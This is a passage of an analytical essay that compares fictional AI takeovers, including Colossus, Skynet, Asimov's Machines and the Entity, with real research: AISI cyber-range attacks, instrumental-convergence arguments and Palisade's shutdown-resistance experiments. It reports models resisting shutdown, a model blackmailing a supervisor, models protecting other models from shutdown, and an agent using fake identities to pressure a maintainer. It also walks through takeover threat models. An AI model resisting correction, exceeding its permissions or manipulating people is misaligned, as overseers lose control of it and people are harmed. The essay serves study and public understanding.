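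Upkeep is a weak point, since Colossus depends on people to service its missiles. In the film, technicians begin to disable the warheads under cover of routine maintenance, and Colossus detonates two missiles in their silos when it finds out. It also puts its designer, Charles Forbin, under constant surveillance, but he persuades it to allow him private time with a colleague by claiming she is his mistress, and she carries his messages. Colossus misses this even though it is watching one man with every camera it wants, so it is hard to believe that it could supervise millions of people. It would have to rely on most of them being too frightened to resist.

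### Managing affairs with consent

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", four computers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world's economy. Then World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin agrees, but she thinks the Machines expected the disobedience and allowed for it in their next instructions. She concludes that they caused the small losses themselves, to ease their opponents out of important jobs.

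The Machines gain control by giving advice, which people take because it has nearly always been good. This kind of control needs no illicit access, but it needs more knowledge than any other kind and the willing cooperation of almost everybody. Accurate figures would be the hardest thing to get. Managers often have reasons to misreport what their factories can do, as Soviet planners found, and a machine that plans a whole economy would have to detect all the false figures. Calvin simply trusts the Machines to correct for people's behaviour.

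Consent is much narrower in Budrys's *Michaelmas*. Laurent Michaelmas, a famous television newsman, uses a program called Domino to read and alter what passes over the world's communication lines, and the two secretly steer politics. Only Michaelmas has agreed to this. Everyone else cooperates because the news, records and telephone calls seem normal. Domino gains its access through decades of quiet growth, but Budrys doesn't explain how one man could check the decisions of a program that manages a whole planet, and if Michaelmas can't, his own consent doesn't mean much either.

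People have begun to give AI systems some of this work. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners advise infrastructure operators on how to add AI to the systems that run physical equipment. They mention efficiency and better decisions among the benefits. The guidance covers AI as part of a plant that people still run, which is very different from what Asimov imagined.

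*Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that people will give AI much more control of important systems. It argues that powerful AIs won't need to seize these systems because "humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". People might not notice when this becomes hard to reverse, a problem that some forecasts of gradual loss of human influence discuss. But thousands of companies make these decisions separately, and an AI that schedules repairs at one water company has no authority at another.

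### Acting through people

Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, self-published in 2006, begins after the death of Matthew Sobol, a computer game designer. When a program he left monitoring the news finds his obituary, it arranges the deaths of two of his programmers. It then blackmails companies and recruits followers, some through an online game. It gives each follower small tasks and rewards, and few understand the whole plan. The program follows a very long list of instructions that Sobol wrote in advance, and it isn't conscious or especially intelligent.

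The television series *Person of Interest* has a more modest example. The Machine, a surveillance system built for the US government, loses its memory every night because its designer, Harold Finch, wanted to stop it from developing. It gets around this by inventing a businessman called Ernest Thornhill and setting up a company in his name. Each day it prints out its memory, and the company's clerks type it back in without knowing what it is. The Machine needs very little from them and can pay them like any other employer.

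An AI that controls infrastructure by hiring people needs a bank account, a way to send messages, and enough knowledge of people to choose the right ones. It can also get past a locked gate or operate a switch with no network connection by sending someone it has hired. It needs continuing cooperation, but only from a few people at a time.

The stories play down the risk that people will refuse, make mistakes or tell the police. If an AI sends an improper request to 500 strangers, and each has a one in a hundred chance of agreeing, it is over 99% likely to find at least one helper. But if each also has a one in a hundred chance of reporting the request, at least one report is just as likely. *Person of Interest* avoids this problem because nothing about the clerks' job looks criminal. Suarez relies more on luck, or on Sobol having predicted people's behaviour extremely well.

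AI agents have already tried to use people this way. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. The project's maintainer had to approve the code, so the agent created fake identities online, much as the Machine invents Thornhill, and used them to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused.

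### Tests of AI attacks on simulated networks

In most of these stories, the machine either has access to infrastructure from the start or gains it without explanation. The best public evidence on whether AI could gain access on its own comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts an entire attack.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a company's network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

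Cooling Tower is closer to the stories because its target is an industrial control system. It has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed at first, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says both got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial controls. Their failures therefore weren't evidence that they couldn't handle the controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

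AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, announced in December 2026. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with much stronger security and no planted way in. The goal was administrative control of the research department's Windows computers.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
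| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table may be chance. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The results on Zero Energy are far too lopsided to be chance. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

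The attacks were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

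The networks were easier targets than many real ones in some respects. On the two older ranges, AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network, there were no defenders, and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI mistakenly set up the network so that the models could reach protected systems from the start, though they had no password. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The simulated company was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. The lack of forgotten systems probably made the attack harder, since they are often the easiest way in.

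Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that the results shouldn't be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

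These results are mostly about office computers, but the American contractor Booz Allen tested models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory built to resemble a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the company's objectives, the last of which was to find and move a robotic arm. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. One model also found a possible way to take control of a protective relay, the last line of defence in a power grid.

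The equipment sometimes blocked the models' commands. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way. They mostly used ordinary functions and weak passwords, as a skilled engineer could have, but worked much faster. Booz Allen sells security services and chose the objectives, so these details are more informative than the perfect score.

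Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos gave ten models the information they needed and asked them to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans about nine times in ten. But the models, like novelists, sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

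There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The security company Dragos reported in May 2026 that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water system as a possible route to industrial equipment, but there was no sign that the intruder reached the controls. In the six months before Booz Allen's report, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly blamed AI for these attacks.

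Each of these tests ends when the model has gained access, caused an effect or written a plan. None required a model to keep a water system running for a month. The tests are therefore evidence about the first two kinds of control at most, and much better evidence about whether a model can damage or disrupt infrastructure than about whether it can replace the operators.

### The dependence problem

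An AI that disables the power grid also shuts down its own computers once their backup power runs out. A data centre typically has batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. After that it needs fuel deliveries, which depend on drivers and on refineries and pumps that need electricity themselves. Bester's OBO doesn't need the grid because it has solar panels, but its orbit won't last for ever, and the story ends with Jake and Florinda wondering how long it has left.

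By the end of the fourth season of *Person of Interest*, the Machine has hidden itself in equipment all over the American power grid. A rival AI, Samaritan, hunts it by cutting off the power in one area after another, until Finch and his friends save what they can of the Machine in a briefcase.

Electricity is the most urgent need, but not the only one. The research group AI Impacts argues on its blog that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever. A data centre with 100,000 chips that lasted six years on average would need about 46 new ones a day once failures were spread evenly over time.

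In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, describes what an AI would need to escape this dependence. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, joined to mines, factories, chip plants and robots, can maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Such systems, which do not yet exist, would keep going even if a plague killed everyone.

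The simplest reply is that an AI could prepare. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it overlooked obvious partial solutions. The commenter suggested imagining what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. Presumably such a person could buy spare chips, solar panels and generators without attracting much attention. Some people who think a takeover is possible believe an AI could start from a small base, perhaps one data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots. Sceptics answer that those robots would need parts from factories all over the world and would start to break down within weeks or months.

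Preparation on a larger scale is hard to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that people would see an AI building an army of ordinary robots and attack before it had finished. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or unplug.

An AI might solve that by waiting until robots are running the mines and power plants. If companies build the robots for their own reasons, nobody has cause for alarm. In its essay, MIRI expects AIs to use the resources people give them to build their own power supplies and supply chains. But waiting is risky. Developers often replace their models, sometimes within months, and an AI that waits ten years may find that its successor has different aims or that people have discovered its plans. The commenter on AI Impacts also accepted that a power-seeking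 AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for some time.

An AI could also keep people working, since a takeover doesn't require killing anyone. Colossus does this with threats, and Asimov's Machines do it with good advice. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could outnumber them and have more resources. An AI in that position could pay people for maintenance, as the Machine pays its clerks.

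The AI would then depend on people who might stop working. A strike by power workers would threaten it as much as a bomb would, but only if the workers knew they were working for it and were willing to lose their own electricity too. Dependence on workers is therefore a strong objection to stories in which a machine wrecks civilisation overnight and carries on alone, but a much weaker one to stories in which people keep going to work.

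## What the machine wants

An AI that depends on power workers and chip factories has a practical reason to keep people alive. AM, the computer in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", needs nobody to look after it. It has ruled a dead planet for 109 years and keeps five people alive only to hurt them. Knowing what a machine depends on is therefore little help in predicting how it will treat people, unless we also know what it wants.

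The machine in these stories usually has one of five motives: hatred, self-defence, a desire to help without limits, a desire to protect people that ends in confining them, or a narrow task that requires more and more control.

### Five motives

Ted, the narrator of Ellison's story, works out why AM hates people. AM can raise hurricanes and remake human bodies, but it can't go anywhere or create anything, and it blames its makers. Ellison gave much the same explanation in an interview published in 2013, comparing AM to a child whose family doesn't love it or pay it any attention.

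Confinement would be a good explanation for AM's hatred if AM were a person. People hate confinement because they have bodies that need to move and minds that get bored, but the governments that built AM to coordinate troops and weapons had no reason to give it either trait. Ellison doesn't explain how it came to have them. The hatred also serves no practical aim, since almost any such aim would have led AM to kill the five survivors or forget about them.

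Skynet's motive is self-defence, but the threat it responds to differs between the *Terminator* films. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future explains that the defence computer "got smart" and decided in a microsecond that all people were a threat, including those on its own side. He doesn't mention anybody trying to turn it off. Of the first three films, only *Terminator 2* (1991) shows self-defence in the ordinary sense. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet attacks first, as in the 1984 film. It spreads a virus through civilian computers so that the military will give it control to clear the virus, and it strikes as soon as it has that control.

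In Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", Joe means no harm. Ducky, the repairman who tells the story, thinks Joe just wants to work properly, as any good machine would. Joe combines all the information people have ever stored and turns off the filters that blocked some answers. The logics in people's homes then suggest chemicals for sobering up, give small children advice about sex, and plan robberies and murders. When Ducky tracks Joe down and unplugs him, Joe doesn't resist.

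In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a single brain on the distant planet Wing IV operates all the robots. People sign over their property in return for the robots' service, so the takeover is legal. The inventor, Sledge, no longer trusted anyone with control of his machines after an earlier discovery of his was turned into weapons that ruined his world. He ordered the robots to serve people and guard them from harm, and he made the order impossible for anyone, including himself, to change. When he tries to destroy the brain, the robots stop him and operate on his own brain, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he never invented them.

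In Hertling's *Avogadro Corp*, David Ryan develops an email program called ELOPe. He fears that the company will cancel the project because it uses too many servers, so he secretly tells ELOPe to help the project survive. To carry out this instruction, ELOPe writes emails in employees' names, obtains more servers, hires contractors, and arranges armed protection for floating data centres. It also gets one of Ryan's colleagues to travel across the country by sending him a false message that his father is ill.

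Programs have made smaller mistakes of this kind in laboratories. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Its reward was a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted, as Sledge's order was. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the conditions of its training.

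### Awareness, fear and attack

In the *Terminator 2* version, Skynet attacks because it has become aware of itself. Many other stories use the same reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine becomes aware of itself.
2. Anything that is aware of itself fears death.
3. The machine learns that people can switch it off.
4. It therefore fears people.
5. It attacks them before they can act.

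Self-awareness is a strange trigger for a takeover. The physicist David Deutsch pointed out in 2012 that programmers could easily make a computer recognise itself in a mirror, a limited form of self-awareness that would be fairly useless. He expects an artificial general intelligence to be capable of deeper self-awareness, but only because it could be aware of anything else too. If he is right, self-awareness comes with general ability and does little by itself. Chatbots can already tell users which company made them and that the company will probably replace them, and this has not led to anything alarming.

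The link between awareness and fear has the least support. A moth dodges a bat, presumably without first reflecting on its own existence. Animals avoid death because ancestors that avoided it left more offspring, but a defence computer has no such evolutionary history. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an alien would be more likely than an AI to share human concerns such as injury and reputation, because the alien would have evolved. Programs that copy themselves with small changes may be an exception. After enough rounds of copying and deletion, the copies that are hardest to delete would remain, whether or not they were aware.

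A machine could easily learn from its manual that people can switch it off. It could respond by attacking them, but it could also hide, copy itself, bargain, or become so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Nuclear war would be a poor choice for any machine that still depends on people. These films usually include an attack because audiences want to see one.

Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all serious accounts of the danger from AI dismiss the idea of a robot uprising and treat spontaneous hostility as a human trait wrongly attributed to machines. The danger they describe comes from indifference. Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way.

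Hawking's comparison explains how people could be harmed without anyone wanting it, but not why a machine without hatred or fear would resist being switched off.

### Staying on in order to finish the job

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation in a lecture at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he asked the audience to imagine a powerful robot that cares only about winning games of chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to stop anyone from doing so. Its aim also gives it a reason to break into other computers and copy itself.

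Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the chess robot has a reason to rob banks, because it could use the money for chess books and tutors. It would keep copies of its data in different places, as P-1 does. It would object to anyone who wanted it to play draughts too, because that would leave less time for chess. Its aim gives it no reason to avoid murder. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", and he expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

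Bostrom turned this into a general argument and avoided the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, he notes, but most of them do it, because failing to do so would get in the way of other things they want. The argument depends on several premises:

1. The system has a goal that lies some way in the future, and it chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
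2. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so its intelligence doesn't guarantee that the goal is a decent one.
3. For nearly any goal, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the goal unchanged and to gain resources.
4. The system is capable enough to recognise this and do something about it.
5. Nothing else the system cares about outweighs the benefit.

If all of these conditions hold, the system will probably try to stay on and gain resources, even against people's wishes, because both help with almost any final goal. Goals that are useful in this way are called instrumental goals.

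Some systems have no goals in the required sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the moves it searches through. That is true of ordinary chess programs, which can't consider being unplugged because it isn't a move in chess. Omohundro's robot is different because it can plan in the physical world. AI agents are now somewhere in between, since an agent that runs commands on a computer can often affect the files and programs that control how it runs.

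The claim that intelligence and goals can vary separately is about what is possible. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Nobody would build it, and a model trained on human writing will start with a lot of information about what people value. But the claim does mean we can't assume that a machine clever enough to take over would be too wise to want to.

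An agent is more likely to finish its task if nobody can switch it off. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance is 90% of 80%, or 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, and the same calculation applies to any task. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even though it has no innate wish to live.

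People most often leave out the last premise. If the agent also counts disobeying an order as worse than losing those 18 points, it will leave the switch alone. Omohundro allows for this when he says "unless", and much of the later dispute is about how often it would happen.

Bostrom's version also differs from the films in that the machine would try to preserve its goal more than itself. A program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. Skynet and P-1 behave more as if they had a single life to protect. Several of the agents that broke into Hugging Face risked their own runs to help the others, which is closer to what Bostrom describes.

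### Stories that had the idea earlier

Susan Calvin makes this argument in Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". She reasons that the Machines must prevent harm to humanity, and that losing them would do humanity more harm than anything else, so their first concern is to preserve themselves for people's sake. This is why they push their opponents out of important jobs. Asimov meant this to be reassuring, and it is the same reasoning as the chess robot's.

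Williamson anticipated part of this idea in 1947. His robots protect their original order from anyone who wants to change it, which Bostrom regards as an even more basic instrumental goal than survival. But they do so because Sledge designed them that way, not because they worked out that a changed order would stop them from guarding people.

In Stanley Kubrick's film, HAL 9000 tells the astronaut Dave Bowman that the mission is too important to let him endanger it, so HAL is protecting itself for the sake of its task. In the novel, which Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL has never slept and believes that disconnection is death. The film's HAL fits Omohundro's argument better, at least until Bowman starts removing its memory and it says it is afraid.

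P-1 has instructions to look for memory and avoid detection, so it doesn't have to discover that these are useful. In *Avogadro Corp*, Ryan asks ELOPe only to keep a project alive, and ELOPe works out for itself that servers and armed guards would help. The novel is the clearest example of this kind of discovery among the network stories, but Hertling published it three years after Omohundro's lecture, so he can't have anticipated the argument.

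### Objections from philosophers

Since 2024 several philosophers have argued that the instrumental-goal argument proves less than many people think. J. Dmitri Gallow considered an agent whose desires are random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that random desires only bias the agent towards particular choices and don't guarantee any of them. He did find that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards choices that leave more options open later.

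A simplified example shows where such a bias comes from. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of *n* outcomes if it stays on, and being off is one more outcome. If its desires are random, each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers to stay on with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 50% when *n* is 1, 90% when *n* is 9 and 99% when *n* is 99. With more options, the agent is more likely to resist being turned off, but there is always some chance that it would rather be off.

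Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He shows that power is useful for most goals, on several definitions of power. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they offer unless one knows the agent's goals. For instance, control of a country's ports might give one agent more power than control of its radio stations, and give another agent less. The problem largely disappears when one of the options is control of nearly everything. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute power. That makes it hard to test, because nobody can safely experiment on such an agent.

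David Thorstad objects that an agent doesn't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, Thorstad writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI will want power so badly, and care so little about anything else, that it is willing to destroy or permanently subjugate humanity to get it.

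Thorstad also doubts that developers will produce such a system by accident. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the older picture of a machine that takes every order literally, but it only shows what a model says in a conversation. The Hugging Face agents knew that their attack was unethical and joined it anyway, so moral understanding evidently doesn't always control behaviour. Nobody died in that attack, though, and it was far less serious than the catastrophe that Thorstad doubts will happen.

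Another dispute concerns how goals carry over from training to new situations. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered an agent that was equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. They showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never met one, and that a model that has learned to honour requests to stop would probably honour a new one. His criticism seems right for situations that resemble the training, but it is harder to judge whether an AI's first real opportunity to take control of something would resemble it.

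Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown if it expects better results from staying on. Thorstad replies that the result leaves out what the agent learns when somebody asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that something is going badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the outcome may decide it would do better to switch off. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who would rather eat whatever it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

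The reply works if the agent cares about what people want and trusts their warning. An agent that cared only about chess would take the request as evidence that someone was about to stop it from playing. So the disagreement is about what training instills in these systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) draws a similar lesson from other recent critics, including one who argues that agents with different goals may well adopt different intermediate strategies. It argues that the critics do not refute the safety concern but change what supporters have to show by experiment.

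### Experiments with shutdown

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, they told the model that the next use of this command would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

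In that version, the researchers had not told the models to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. At that rate, about twenty of every thousand agents would probably still resist the order.

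In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed a less alarming explanation. The research team read the reasoning that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the same test. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, trying to finish the maths problems because it treated them as its main job. When the team explained that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

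Thorstad describes two further variations by the same team, which used three leading models. Resistance fell to zero when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen, by carrying on to the next task as usual. It also fell to zero when the models were told that they would be shut down and wiped because a more capable system was replacing them. A machine that was afraid to die should have resisted more after hearing that. This is about the best evidence against a *Terminator*-style reading of these results.

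Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, however. Grok 4 still resisted two-thirds of the time after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown even if that interrupted its work. The other models understood this instruction well enough, so the wording was probably not to blame. Grok 4 seems to have given the instruction too little weight, which is more worrying than misunderstanding it.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. One of Palisade's researchers wrote that he and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. Instrumental reasoning can be narrow or broad. An agent reasons narrowly if it interferes with shutdown because it sees that shutdown would prevent it from completing its task. It reasons broadly if training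 has left it with a tendency to keep itself running whatever it is doing. The experiments are good evidence of the narrow kind but very little evidence of the broad kind.

Palisade Research tried the same idea in February 2026 with a language model controlling a physical robot. As before, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

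Some of the evidence from 2026 fits neither a drive to finish a task nor a drive to survive. In April, Fortune reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human habit of protecting others, or might be generally reluctant to harm other agents. A model could also protect another as an instrumental goal if the other was useful to its task, but protecting an unfamiliar model would usually not help with that task.

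None of these tests put anyone in danger, including the 2025 test in which Claude blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task with models that developers have since replaced, so the rates they measured are a poor guide to what a newer model would do with more at stake.

### Which motives have a real counterpart

Of the machines in these stories, Joe has the closest real counterpart, a language model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse any. Such a model will help with many harmful requests, and developers put considerable effort into teaching models to decline them. In Leinster's story Joe removes the filters on his own initiative, while in practice a user usually finds a way around them or a developer switches them off for a test.

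ELOPe's motive also has a clear counterpart in real systems, though on a far smaller scale. The shutdown experiments show models putting a narrow task ahead of people's ability to stop them, and the Hugging Face agents took over other people's computers to try to pass a test. No system has yet gone as far as using armed guards in pursuit of such a task. Williamson's robots illustrate a badly chosen goal well, but a modern model would probably understand that Sledge didn't want to live like that. His story is more realistic about how hard it is to correct a mistake once the machine protects its own instructions. "Colossus" presents a similar problem with the aim of preventing war.

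An AI might well interfere with its off switch, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*. The moment of self-awareness, the fear, and the immediate decision to kill everyone are story conventions, and there is no good reason to expect them from a real AI. The instrumental-goal argument also gives no reason to expect hatred like AM's. A language model could write AM's speeches, since its training data probably includes Ellison's work. An agent that had learned such a role from fiction might even act on it, but it would be imitating a resentment that Ellison invented for a machine that couldn't leave its own tunnels.

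## How people respond and whether it can be switched off

People in these stories tend to respond in the same order, whatever the machine wants. Odd things go wrong, and somebody offers an ordinary explanation. A few specialists work out the real cause, but officials delay or keep the matter secret. Then somebody tries to cut the power or the connection, and the attempt either fails or succeeds with heavy losses.

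Few stories include every step. Clarke's engineers get from the ringing telephones to the unresponsive satellites without any officials obstructing them. In the last part of Forster's "The Machine Stops", most residents never get past the first step, because they get used to each new fault. In "A Logic Named Joe", Ducky begs a technician to shut down the central equipment that serves everyone's logics. The technician refuses. He says the equipment does the computing for every business office and carries nearly all the broadcasts, and that without it people would have to go back to a kind of civilisation they have forgotten how to run. His refusal is reasonable, since a shutdown might well do more harm than Joe has done so far.

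The characters who explain away the first faults are often more sensible than they seem to readers, who know what kind of story it is. Suppose that one odd fault in 10,000 comes from a rogue program, and that a test catches every such case but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary faults. The test will flag about 100 ordinary faults for each one caused by a rogue program, so a technician who assumes that a flagged fault is ordinary will be right about 99% of the time.

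### The Entity

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) give officials a much larger part. President Biden watched the first film at Camp David. In the films, an AI called the Entity tricks the crew of a Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*, into sinking it with their own torpedo, then disappears into the world's networks. It can get into defence, intelligence and financial systems, and it can imitate a colleague's voice over the radio. The wreck holds the Entity's original source code, in a chamber that opens with a two-part key. Whoever has the code can control the Entity or destroy it.

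Secrecy wastes a lot of time. Denlinger, the American Director of National Intelligence, knows what the key opens and that the Entity began as a cyber weapon meant to sabotage the submarine. Other officials and several governments chase the key without knowing either. The secret agent Ethan Hunt wants to destroy the Entity, so his own government hunts him.

The governments want to capture the Entity because each would gain an enormous advantage by controlling it and would be in serious danger if a rival did. Even if two governments would both rather see it destroyed than lose the race for it, they would have trouble agreeing to destroy it, because the one that reached the code first could copy it before destroying the original, and the other couldn't check. Each therefore has a reason to keep racing, which is probably the most realistic thing in the films.

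The officials have much less reason to assume that they could control the Entity once they had the code. Denlinger tries to form an alliance with it, and its human agent, Gabriel, kills him. After the Entity abandons Gabriel, he hopes to control it himself.

In the second film, the Entity is taking over the nuclear powers' missiles one country at a time. The American president, Erika Sloane, has three days before it controls them all. Her advisers want her to strike first, but she refuses and lets Hunt dive to the wreck instead. The Entity needs somewhere to survive the war it is about to start and has chosen a digital bunker in South Africa. There, just before the missiles launch, Hunt's team uses the recovered code and a piece of malware to trick it into entering a portable drive.

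The trap works because the Entity depends on hardware, as P-1 does when it moves into a guarded computer centre. An AI that started a nuclear war would need a shelter with its own power, and very few places would do. The films are less convincing about what happens to the copies that a program spread across the world's networks would presumably have left behind. Nobody destroys the Entity, either. At the end, a team member gives the drive containing it to Hunt, who had said that nobody should have it.

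### "Kill Switch"

"Kill Switch", a 1998 episode of *The X-Files* written by William Gibson and Tom Maddox, is a story on a much smaller scale. Donald Gelman, a Silicon Valley pioneer, has released an AI he created onto the internet and now writes a virus to destroy it. The AI finds out and makes anonymous telephone calls that bring rival drug dealers and two US marshals to the diner where he is working, and he dies in the shooting that follows. The AI also controls a military satellite and fires its beam weapon at anyone else who threatens it.

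Two FBI agents, Fox Mulder and Dana Scully, investigate with the help of Esther Nairn, who worked with Gelman. No committee meets, and no government tries to capture the AI. The agents have to find the right computer, and Mulder does so through paperwork. The AI needs a fast connection, and a government contact tells him about a secret high-capacity line in Virginia. It leads to a trailer full of equipment, where the AI takes him prisoner. Needing a lot of bandwidth or power makes an AI easier to trace, a problem the Entity never has.

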